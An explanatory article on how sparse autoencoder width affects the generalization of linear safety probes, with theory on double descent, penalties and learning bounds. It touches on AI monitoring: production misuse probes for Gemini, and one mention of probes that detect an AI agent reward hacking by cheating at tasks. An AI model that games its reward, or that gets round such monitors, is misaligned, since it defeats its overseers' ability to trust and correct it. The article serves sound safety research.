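# How Sparse Autoencoder Width Affects the Generalization of Safety Probes

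## Safety probes, sparse autoencoders and the meaning of width

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, to produce a score for some property such as harmful intent. Most probes use these activations directly. Others first pass them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites them as a combination of patterns from a large learned dictionary. Dictionaries range from a few thousand patterns to tens of millions, and anyone who builds a probe on an SAE has to pick a size. Researchers disagree on whether that choice affects how well the probe does on prompts outside its training data.

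### What a linear probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. The activation is the vector of d numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds everything up:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of d weights, b is a constant and s is the score. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a large positive score gives p close to 1.

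Developers usually find the weights by logistic regression. They collect n example prompts, label each one as positive or negative for the concept (the property that the probe should detect), and run the language model on them to record the activations. An optimizer then adjusts w and b to lower the average loss, which is −log p on a positive example and −log(1 − p) on a negative one. The loss on a positive example is about 4.6 when the probe gives it a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, so confident mistakes add heavily to the average. The language model stays fixed during training. When the probe is in use, its operator sets a threshold and acts on any prompt that scores above it.

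### Probes in production

The main advantage of safety probes is their low cost. They use activations that the language model has already computed, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. A second language model can also screen prompts for misuse, but it can double the cost if it is about as capable as the first.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored each classifier by a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. Their selected probe had an error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, had an error of 2.04%, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Combining the two did better than either alone.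 The combined system trusts the probe when its score is extreme and passes the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is less certain than the difference in cost. These findings informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini, though the team reports that its methods do little against attacks that adapt to the defence.

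Safety probes can target a model's own misbehavior as well as misuse by users. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when an AI agent is earning its reward by cheating at a task.

The Gemini probes work directly on activations, without an SAE. One reason to add an SAE is to make the probe easier to interpret. A human reviewer can't interpret a weight on the 1,207th number of an activation, but can check a weight on a pattern that appears when the text concerns dangerous pathogens. Some researchers also hoped that a probe built from meaningful patterns would need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

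### The sparse autoencoder

Single numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction in the d-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap a little. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation into W feature values, and its decoder turns the feature values back into an approximate activation:

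f(x) = JumpReLU(E x + a)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

E is a W × d matrix, D is a d × W matrix, and a and c are vectors of constants. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f(x) is the amount of that direction in the activation. Each of the W units is a feature (many papers say "latent") and has a value on each input. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero, so feature values are never negative. A feature "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature for the language model Gemma 2 9B that fires on the English phrase "living room".

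These equations follow Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that many probing studies use. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

over billions of tokens of ordinary text. The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a charge of λ for every nonzero feature. Nobody labels anything at this stage, and the SAE is finished before the probe's builder turns up with examples of harmful prompts.

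Three numbers describe a trained sparse autoencoder. Width, W, is the number of features in the dictionary. L0 is the average number of features that are nonzero on one token. Reconstruction error is usually reported as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average.

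Width and L0 are separate choices. A dictionary of a million features can have the same L0 as one of sixteen thousand, with each feature firing less often. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range of L0. That range may be somewhat low. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that the right L0 is 200 to 250 for one middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

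Lieberum and colleagues found that, other things being equal, wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given L0. But in their collection, the SAEs with 16 thousand features were trained on 4 billion tokens and those with 1 million features on 16 billion, so any difference between the two may be partly due to training data. The nominal width can also overstate how many features are ever active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

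It helps to be clear about what an SAE can give a probe. The encoder computes the features from the activation alone, so they hold no information that the activation lacks. What changes is how easily a linear classifier can get at it. Substituting the decoder equation into a probe's score gives

w·x = (Dᵀw)·f(x) + w·c + w·(x − x̂)

The first term on the right is a linear probe on the features, and the second is a constant. So every linear probe on the activation has a near-copy among the linear probes on the features. The two differ by the last term, which comes from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct and shrinks as reconstruction improves. Some probes on the features have no linear counterpart on the activation, because the thresholds in the encoder make them nonlinear in x. This is an argument for width, but it only establishes that good weights exist. Training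 may not find those weights from a limited number of labelled examples, and this causes most of the problems with wide dictionaries.

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose someone uses a 20-token prompt to ask a model for help spreading a pathogen through the air. The model produces one activation per token at the chosen layer. The encoder converts the last token's activation into, say, 131,072 feature values, of which about 100 are nonzero.

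Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers for prompts about bioweapons and described the kinds of features the classifiers use. One feature fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens and another on how to turn something into an aerosol. A third fires on instructions about academic formatting. It often had a large negative weight because those instructions appeared with harmless requests in the synthetic training prompts.

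Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pathogen feature has a value of 6 and a weight of 0.5, and the aerosol feature has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.8. The formatting feature has a weight of −0.7 but contributes nothing because its value on this prompt is 0. If the constant is −4 and the other weights are zero, the score is 3.0 + 3.2 − 4 = 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. A reviewer can see which features contributed to the score.

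### Combining tokens

The last token's activation can carry information about everything before it, but it may not carry the information a probe needs. A developer can instead pool the values from all tokens into one vector per prompt, taking either the maximum or the sum of each feature over the tokens. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed the features and in some versions then binarized them, replacing each sum above 1 with 1 and every other sum with 0.

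Pooling makes the input much less sparse. Feature values are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and a feature is nonzero in the sum if it fires on even one token of the prompt. (The same goes for the maximum.) A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. If every feature were equally likely to fire on every token, independently, the expected number of nonzero features after T tokens would be

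W × (1 − (1 − L0/W)^T)

For an L0 of 100 and a prompt of 200 tokens, this comes to about 11,600 features in a dictionary of 16,384 and about 19,800 in a dictionary of 1,048,576. Actual counts are lower because real text stays on a topic and some features fire far more often than others. Still, Bricken and colleagues report around 100 times more active features per prompt when taking the maximum over tokens than when using only the last token. Sums also grow with the length of the prompt, so a probe on sums can partly measure length.

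### Dense, whole-dictionary and k-sparse probes

A dense probe is a linear classifier trained directly on the activation, without an SAE. It has d weights and is the baseline that any probe on SAE features has to beat.

A whole-dictionary probe is a linear classifier on all W features. Making the dictionary wider gives it more weights to fit.

A k-sparse probe uses only k of the W features in the autoencoder's dictionary, chosen before the classifier is trained. The usual rule is to pick the features whose average values differ most between the positive and negative training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used k = 16 and k = 128. Widening the dictionary adds features to choose from but does not change the number of weights in the probe, so a result about width for k-sparse probes need not hold for probes that use all W features, or vice versa.

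### Penalties, test sets and AUC

A probe with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on the weights to the loss. An L2 penalty, or ridge, is proportional to the sum of squared weights. It pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight gets smaller, so it shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. An L1 penalty, or lasso, is proportional to the sum of absolute weights. It pushes equally hard however small the weight is, so many weights reach zero. Bricken and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used L1 for probes on features and L2 for probes on raw activations, while Gallifant and colleagues used L2 for probes on the whole dictionary.

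Careful researchers split their data into three sets because they have to choose the strength of the penalty as well as fit the weights. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings, including the penalty strength and sometimes the SAE, and compute the final score on the test set. That score is an unbiased estimate only if the test set played no part in the earlier choices.

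A probe's score is often its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this is also a weakness when judging a deployed monitor. A probe can rank most prompts well and still raise too many false alarms at the threshold its operator needs.

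Results on a clean test set can still be misleading if the test set resembles the training set more than it resembles real use. Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the inputs a probe was trained on and those it is used on, such as a different language or a much longer prompt. In the Gemini work, a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed about 14% of short attack prompts. It missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of computer code, a type of prompt absent from the training data, because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The selected probe, which takes the highest score over short windows of tokens, missed 3% of the same long attacks, also without any long prompts in training.

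### The scale of the problem

Many of the published comparisons use Gemma 2 9B. Its activations have about 3,600 numbers, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries for its middle layer range from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. Studies often choose SAEs with an L0 near 100. Labelled examples are much scarcer, and Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 per task. With 1,024 examples, the types of probe compare as follows.

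| Probe | Weights | Weights per training example |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse, k = 16 | 16 | 0.02 |
| k-sparse, k = 128 | 128 | 0.13 |
| Dense | about 3,600 | 3.5 |
| Whole-dictionary, W = 16,384 | 16,384 | 16 |
| Whole-dictionary, W = 131,072 | 131,072 | 128 |
| Whole-dictionary, W = 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

When a probe has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights usually classify the training set perfectly, but they classify some new prompts differently. Even the dense probe has more weights than examples.

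If the probe uses only the last token and each prompt activates about 100 features, 1,024 training prompts can activate at most about 100,000 different features. In a million-feature dictionary, at least nine tenths of the features are then zero on every training example. With either penalty, the weights on those features stay at zero, so the probe ignores them when they fire on a new prompt.

Published tests conflict on how dictionary width affects probes under these conditions. Wider dictionaries produced better probes in some tests and worse ones in others, while in the rest width made no real difference.

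## Test error when a probe uses every feature in the dictionary

Widening the dictionary gives a whole-dictionary probe more weights to learn from the same labelled examples. For least squares, the simplest way to fit a linear rule, the effect of the extra weights on test error can be calculated exactly. It depends on the ratio of variables to examples and on how the variables relate to one another, so a hundred thousand variables can ruin a fit or do it almost no harm.

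### Fewer variables than examples

Suppose each example has many variables, independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that its label is a number:

y = β·x + noise

Here β is the list of true weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. A fit uses n examples and p of the variables (for a whole-dictionary probe, p would be W). A is the sum of the squared true weights on the variables the fit uses, and M is the same sum for the variables it leaves out. Because the variables are independent with variance 1, A and M are also the amounts of label variance that the two groups explain.

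Least squares picks the p weights that minimize the total squared error on the training set. The average squared error on a new example is then the sum of σ², which no fit can reduce; M, the missing signal; and the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

When p is below n, that distance is entirely variance, which comes from chance variation between training sets. Each variable's training values form a list of n numbers, and the other p − 1 variables can reproduce part of that list. Only the leftover part, which has n − p + 1 dimensions, helps determine that variable's weight. If the leftover part has squared length L, the fitted weight has variance (M + σ²)/L. M is added to σ² because signal from missing variables acts as noise. For Gaussian variables, the average of 1/L is 1/(n − p − 1), so the p weights together contribute (M + σ²) × p/(n − p − 1).

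As the number of features p approaches the number of training examples n, the part of each feature that isn't a linear combination of the others shrinks almost to zero. Fitting the noise in the training labels then requires very large weights, which cause very large errors on new examples.

### More variables than examples

Once p exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Theorists usually study the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give two reasons why it is a natural choice. Gradient descent on the squared error ends there if the weights start at zero, and so does ridge regression as its penalty goes to zero. With the training examples as the rows of a matrix X, the fit is

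β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

so the fitted weights are a combination of the n training examples. Such a combination can only point in n of the p available directions. On average, n random directions out of p capture a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true weights. The fit loses the rest, A × (1 − n/p), and this loss is the shrinkage.

The variance calculation works as before, with examples and variables swapped. To match one example's label, the fit uses the part of that example that can't be built from the other n − 1 examples. This part has p − n + 1 dimensions. Summing over the n examples gives a variance of (M + σ²) × n/(p − n − 1). The variance falls as p grows because the fit can spread the noise over more weights, keeping each one small.

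Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved that for Gaussian variables the expected test error is exactly

(M + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2

A × (1 − n/p) + (M + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

and infinite in the narrow gap between the two.

This example uses n = 1,000, σ² = 0.25 and a total signal of 1 that is fully available at every p, so A = 1 and M = 0. Predicting zero for every example gives an error of 1.25. The formulas give the following values, where the test error includes the unavoidable 0.25.

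| p | Shrinkage | Variance | Test error | Correlation with the ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| 1,100 | 0.09 | 2.53 | 2.87 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| 131,072 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 1.24 | 0.08 |

The last column is the approximate correlation, on new examples, between the fitted score and the true β·x. Shrinkage alone wouldn't hurt a classifier, because halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged. But scores from the very wide fits also correlate poorly with β·x, so they would rank examples badly.

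In double descent, test error rises as p approaches n and falls again once p exceeds n. The name dates from 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to three decades earlier and stresses that it appears in plain linear models. A well-tuned L2 penalty removes the peak. The second descent is not much use in this example, because the error falls only to 1.00, at p = 2,000, while a fit with 100 variables achieves 0.28. Beyond p = 2,000, the error climbs back toward that of predicting nothing.

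The extra variables in this example add no new signal, but Belkin and colleagues also consider a case with 40 examples and 100 variables that all carry some signal, with a noise variance of 0.04. If the variables are added in random order, every fit with fewer than 40 of them does worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.04. The lowest error, 0.67, comes from using all 100. If someone instead knows which variables matter most and adds them in that order, with the signal of the jth proportional to 1/j², the same formula gives an error of about 0.12 with 14 variables. Using every variable therefore makes sense only when nobody can tell which ones matter most.

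### Variables that repeat the same information

SAE features are not independent, since the encoder computes all of them from one activation. Hastie and colleagues analyze a case closer to this, the latent-space model. The label depends on a small number q of hidden quantities, z, and each variable is a noisy view of them:

y = θ·z + noise

x_j = w_j·z + u_j

The u_j are independent noise. In their version, half of each variable's variance comes from the hidden quantities and half from the noise.

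With q = 20 and the other numbers as in the table, their formulas give a test error of 0.53 at p = 2,000, 0.27 at p = 16,384 and 0.26 at p = 131,072. The best possible error is 0.25. The error still peaks near p = n, and is 2.7 at p = 900, but beyond the peak it keeps falling because each new variable is another measurement of the same 20 quantities, so the measurement noise averages out.

The minimum-norm fit benefits from this without selecting variables. At p = 131,072, the variables have a variance of about 6,555 along each of the 20 directions that correspond to hidden quantities, and a variance of 1 along every other direction. A small weight along a high-variance direction has a large effect on the score, so a fit that keeps the sum of squared weights low uses those directions first. Shrinkage is as severe as before but now falls on the noise, because the fit retains about 98% of the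 true weight along the 20 directions and less than 1% along any other.

The two cases differ in whether the signal is assumed to lie along the directions in which the variables vary most. When the variables are independent with equal variance, they vary equally in every direction, so shrinkage removes signal and noise alike. Hastie and colleagues show that even when the variables are correlated, the error behaves much as it does with independent variables if the true weights are spread evenly over high- and low-variance directions.

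### How closely SAE features match the latent-space model

An SAE's encoder applies a linear map from d numbers to W numbers, then a threshold. Without the threshold, the features would vary in at most d directions (about 3,600 for Gemma 2 9B), however wide the dictionary. Widening it further would only change how strongly the minimum-norm fit shrinks each direction. The threshold removes this limit. That is necessary if the model represents more than d features, as the superposition hypothesis holds, because no linear map can recover more than d independent amounts from d numbers. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis with sparse, nonnegative mixtures.

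Each feature therefore has a part that is linear in the activation and a nonlinear remainder. Hastie and colleagues motivate the latent-space model by replacing this remainder with independent noise in the case of random nonlinear features. If this replacement were also valid for an SAE, the d numbers in the activation would be the hidden quantities, and more features would give better measurements of them.

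Sparsity weakens the argument. As a rough calculation, suppose the encoder's output before the threshold is Gaussian and L0 is 100. The linear part then accounts for about 5% of a feature's variance at a width of 16,384 and about 1% at 131,072, compared with 50% in the latent-space model. The wider dictionary has eight times as many features, but each is less than a fifth as good a linear measurement as a feature in the narrower one, so together they are only about 1.5 times as informative. The true shares are probably higher, because real activations are far from Gaussian and SAE training favors directions in which the activation is usually near zero and occasionally large. But an eightfold increase in width should still yield much less than an eightfold gain in information.

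A probe may also do better with the nonlinear features than with the linear measurements if one of the features matches the concept. A feature for dangerous pathogens rarely fires on ordinary text, but it may fire on a large share of a training set that is half requests for bioweapons, which would give it the high variance that the favorable case requires. A feature for one pathogen might fire on only three prompts out of a thousand. Its variance is then low, so the minimum-norm fit gives it little weight even if it is a perfect sign of harm.

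The theorems also assume variables with lighter tails than SAE features have. If an SAE with 131,072 features has an L0 of 100, its average feature fires on about one token in 1,300. Rescaled to variance 1, such a feature has a fourth moment of about 1,300, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable. The proofs need moments below a fixed bound. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) warn in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that their theorem doesn't apply directly to the nonlinear features that arise in neural networks, because those are not linear mixtures of independent parts. SAE features are also never negative, but this matters less because the constant in the probe can absorb their averages. I wouldn't use the formulas to predict a real probe's error, but they do identify the properties of a dictionary that matter.

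### The effective number of features

Bartlett and colleagues measure a set of variables by its spectrum: the variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on along its principal directions, from largest to smallest. They define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If a few directions dominate, both are small. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k exceeds a fixed multiple of n. Up to constant factors, the noise in the labels then adds

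σ² × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the error of the minimum-norm fit. The fit estimates the k* leading directions as ordinary regression would, at a cost of k*/n. It uses the remaining directions to absorb the noise, which is harmless if there are many more of them than examples and their variances are similar. For the signal to survive, r₀ must also be small compared with n.

Both earlier cases pass the test on noise at p = 131,072. In the latent-space model, k* is 20 and the formula gives about 0.007, which agrees with the exact calculation. The cases differ in r₀, which is about 40 in the latent-space model, well below the 1,000 examples, and 131,072 for independent variables.

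These expressions don't contain W. Copying every feature doubles the dictionary's width, but the minimum-norm fit splits each weight equally between the two copies, so its predictions don't change. Dead features, such as the 65% that never fired in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, have no variance, so they don't affect the predictions either.

If a feature never fires on the training set, its weight stays at zero and any signal it carries counts as missing signal. The number of features that fire at least once depends less on width than one might expect. The next table assumes 1,000 training prompts, with 100 active features on the last token of each, and features that fire independently at equal rates.

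| Width | Features that fire at least once | Share of these that fire on only one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16,300 | 1% |
| 131,072 | 70,000 | 67% |
| 1,048,576 | 95,000 | 95% |

Going from 131,072 features to a million adds more than 900,000 weights to the probe, but only about 25,000 more features ever fire. Real firing rates are very unequal, which lowers the counts in the middle column, while pooling over tokens raises them. The shares in the last column are only rough estimates.

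A feature that fires on a single training prompt has a peculiar effect. Suppose each prompt has some private features of this kind, whose squared values sum to c². The fit can use them to make up any gap g between the prompt's label and the score from the shared features, and doing so adds g²/c² to the sum of squared weights. The minimum-norm fit therefore minimizes

(sum of squared weights on shared features) + (sum of squared gaps)/c²

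This is ridge regression on the shared features with a penalty of c². The private features rarely fire on a new prompt, so the score comes almost entirely from the shared ones. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar effect for random nonlinear features, whose nonlinear part acts as a built-in ridge penalty.

A probe can therefore match every training label and still behave like a regularized one. Widening the dictionary replaces features shared between prompts with features specific to single prompts. This strengthens the built-in penalty, which can help a probe that was overfitting, but it also leaves the probe with less that carries over between prompts, which can only hurt. There is little reason to expect test error to peak as width varies, because the peak would occur where the number of features equals the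 number of training examples, and with 1,000 examples even a dictionary of 16,384 features is far past that point. An unpenalized dense probe is more likely to show a peak, which would come at around 3,600 examples.

### Classes that separate perfectly

In logistic regression, the counterpart of an exact fit is perfect separation, where some choice of weights scores every positive training example above zero and every negative one below zero. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because doubling those weights always lowers it.

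Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens for Gaussian variables. If the labels are coin flips unrelated to the variables, the threshold ratio of variables to examples (p/n) is 1/2, so 500 variables are enough to separate 1,000 random labels. The threshold falls as the signal gets stronger, because the classes are then further apart. It also falls when the classes are unbalanced, to 0.255 if 90% of examples are in one class and the variables are uninformative. In simulations with 4,000 examples, such data never separated when p/n was below 0.24 and always did when it was above 0.28. Correlations between the variables make no difference, as long as none is an exact combination of the others.

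*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the separability threshold to other models for binary labels and to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. SAE features aren't elliptically distributed, but the training set is still trivial to separate if each prompt has a private feature, one that is active on no other training prompt. A probe can classify every training prompt correctly, without learning anything about the concept, by putting a positive weight on a private feature of each positive prompt and a negative weight on a private feature of each negative prompt.

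When the training data are linearly separable, the solution logistic regression finds depends on the optimizer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent without a penalty, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. With labels y_i of +1 and −1, this is the weight vector w of length 1 that maximizes the smallest value of y_i(w·x_i) over the training set. The direction converges extremely slowly, so a probe's weights can depend on when training stopped, even long after its training accuracy reached 100%.

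*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that when p is much larger than n, the minimum-norm fit to the labels separates the classes. If the training examples are also nearly orthogonal and similar in length, as they are with a very large number of independent variables, the fit has almost the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier. The least-squares results should then be a good guide to logistic regression.

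A classifier's error rate can't go to infinity. Montanari and colleagues calculated the test error of the maximum-margin classifier and found that it need not peak at the threshold. When the inputs are independent and equally variable and all the signal is available, the error climbs beyond the threshold toward 50%, the rate of a random guess. In another of their examples, with 400 training examples and the signal spread thinly over 800 variables, the error falls until the classifier has all 800 variables and then rises. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) also varies how the signal grows with the number of variables, either in proportion or with diminishing returns.

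When the variables are random nonlinear functions of d inputs, the error of the maximum-margin classifier also falls steadily as the number of variables grows, and it is lowest when the variables far outnumber the examples. This result assumes that nonlinear features behave like Gaussian ones with the same covariance, which Montanari and colleagues conjecture and support with simulations.

The spectrum has the same role in classification as in regression. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) requires that, excluding a few leading directions, the remaining ones have an effective rank well above n. An L2 penalty adds to that rank, as if it increased the variance of the remaining directions. Private features add to it in the same way, so a very wide dictionary can harm test error less than one would expect from its number of weights.

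### Bounds for predictors on sparse codes

Learning theory offers another route to the question: guarantees on how far test loss can exceed training loss. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, derived what they believed to be the first such bounds for linear predictors on sparse codes. In the notation used here, the leading term for a dictionary with more features than the activation has dimensions is of order

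√(d × W / n)

The bound is too large to be informative, so its growth with the square root of width is not a good argument for small dictionaries. With d = 3,600, W = 16,384 and n = 1,024, it is about 240, for a loss that might range from 0 to 1. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 59 million labelled examples. A second bound, meant for inputs with a very large or infinite number of dimensions, does not depend on d. It is of order √(W² × s / n), where s is the largest number of nonzero features on any example. With s = 100, it is about 5,000.

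Mehta and Gray's bounds also address a harder problem than training a safety probe. In their setting, the learner fits the dictionary and the classifier together on the same labels, so the bounds have to allow for every dictionary the learner might have chosen. This is why they include a factor of d × W, the number of entries in the dictionary, and why they require stable codes, meaning that a slight change to the dictionary must not switch many features on or off. With an SAE, only the probe's weights depend on the labels.

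For a fixed dictionary, the standard bound on the gap between a linear probe's training and test error is of order B × R/√n, where B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, R is a limit on the length of the feature vector, and n is the number of training examples. The bound doesn't depend directly on width. If two dictionaries have a similar L0 and similar feature values, R is about the same for both, so the wider one has a larger bound only if its probe needs larger weights.

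Even this bound is too loose to choose between dictionaries. Montanari and colleagues compared a margin-based bound from the same family with the true error of the maximum-margin classifier on independent variables. The bound never fell below 1, so it could not rule out a classifier that was always wrong. As the number of variables per example grew, the bound fell while the true error rose.

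## How the choice of penalty changes the effect of width

Most of the calculations so far are for fits without a penalty, but people who train probes almost always add one. Its type and strength affect how much width matters, and a badly chosen penalty can make a wider dictionary look better when it is worse.

### How an L2 penalty shrinks each direction

Ridge regression minimizes

(sum of squared training errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

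Its effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the training data. For each direction, let γ² be the sum of the squared coordinates of the n training examples along it, so that γ² is large where the data vary a lot. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along that direction by

γ² / (γ² + λ)

A direction with γ² = 99λ keeps 99% of its weight, while one with γ² = λ/99 keeps 1%.

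Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out the resulting test error for independent Gaussian variables of variance 1. With p variables, a signal of A and a noise variance of σ², each direction adds on average

(λ² × A/p + σ² × γ²) / (γ² + λ)²

The first term is signal lost to shrinkage and the second is variance. Without a penalty, a direction with a small but nonzero γ adds σ²/γ² to the variance, which can be very large. Such directions are common when p is close to n, and they cause the double descent peak.

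The penalty that minimizes the expression is

λ* = p × σ²/A

The best value of λ doesn't depend on γ, so it is the same for every direction. At that value, λ*, each direction adds σ²/(γ² + λ*) to the error. This is never more than A/p, the error from setting the direction's weight to zero, so no direction's error can grow without bound, whatever the ratio of variables to examples.

The next table uses the earlier example, with 1,000 training examples, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. The errors with a penalty are large-sample approximations.

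| p | Test error, no penalty | Test error, λ = 25 | Test error, best λ for each p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 900 | 2.52 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 1,100 | 2.87 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 16,384 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 131,072 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The last column has no peak, but it still rises with p, and tuning barely helps the two widest fits. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that tuned ridge regression never gets worse as p grows when the variables are random projections of a larger set of Gaussian variables. Each added projection captures more of the signal, whereas the extra variables in the table add none. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) proves that for problems that stay equally noisy as variables are added, the tuned error rises steadily with p/n, even if the variables are correlated. So even with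 a tuned penalty, a wider dictionary has to add useful signal to improve the probe.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved their results only for Gaussian variables with equal variance. They also tested random ReLU features, which resemble an SAE encoder with random weights, on 500 labelled images of clothing. As the number of features grew, the error peaked when the penalty was too small but not when it was tuned. In a counterexample they found, the error of tuned ridge regression rises slightly, from 8.16 with one training example to 8.18 with two. This happens because one variable is clean and the other is noisy, and a single λ can't suit both. SAE features probably differ in reliability too, so tuning the penalty isn't guaranteed to prevent such increases in error.

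### Why a penalty that suits one width may not suit another

A penalty of 25 is the best choice for 100 variables. If that penalty is kept at every width, going from 1,100 to 2,000 variables lowers the error from 1.04 to 0.98. With the best penalty at each width, the same change raises the error from 0.68 to 0.89, so the extra width appears to help only because the penalty was tuned for 100 variables.

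Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that no single L2 strength was best for image classifiers of all sizes. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that when the penalty is tuned, error changes in only one direction as the ratio of variables to examples grows, but that a poorly chosen penalty can make it rise and fall.

How λ should scale with width depends on what the new features contain. If they carry no signal, λ* is proportional to p, so it is 64 times as large for 1,048,576 variables as for 16,384. If every new variable adds an equal share of the signal, A grows in proportion to p and less signal is missing. Missing signal acts as noise, so λ* falls.

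The rule also assumes that every variable has variance 1. If two dictionaries have the same L0 and similar feature values, their features have about the same total variance, so the average variance per feature is 64 times smaller in the wider one. When the new features carry no signal, this exactly cancels the increase in λ*. The same penalty is then right for both dictionaries if the features are raw, but wrong for one of them if the features are standardized.

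Private features, the ones that fire on only one training prompt, have a built-in penalty of c², and an explicit penalty of λ adds to it. If c² is already too large, any positive λ makes things worse. Patil and colleagues describe how the best ridge penalty can be negative when variables outnumber examples and the signal lies mostly along high-variance directions. In practice, the only safe approach is to tune the penalty separately for each dictionary.

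### Irrelevant features under L1 and L2

If only a few features in a dictionary matter, the rest harm a probe far less under an L1 penalty than under an L2 penalty. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves two results for logistic regression that show how large the difference can be.

The first is an upper bound on the number of examples L1 needs. If some classifier with r nonzero weights does well, L1 logistic regression comes close to its performance with a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and polynomially with r and the accuracy required. The theorem holds when feature values lie between −1 and 1, the r weights have a limited size, and held-out data determine the strength of the penalty.

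The second is a lower bound on the number of examples that rotation-invariant methods need. A method is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to all the training and test inputs doesn't change its predictions. L2 logistic regression has this property because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. It therefore can't take advantage of a concept lining up with a single feature, because after a rotation that feature is just one direction among many. Ng showed that for any such method there is a problem with only one relevant feature where the number of examples needed grows at least linearly with the total number of features.

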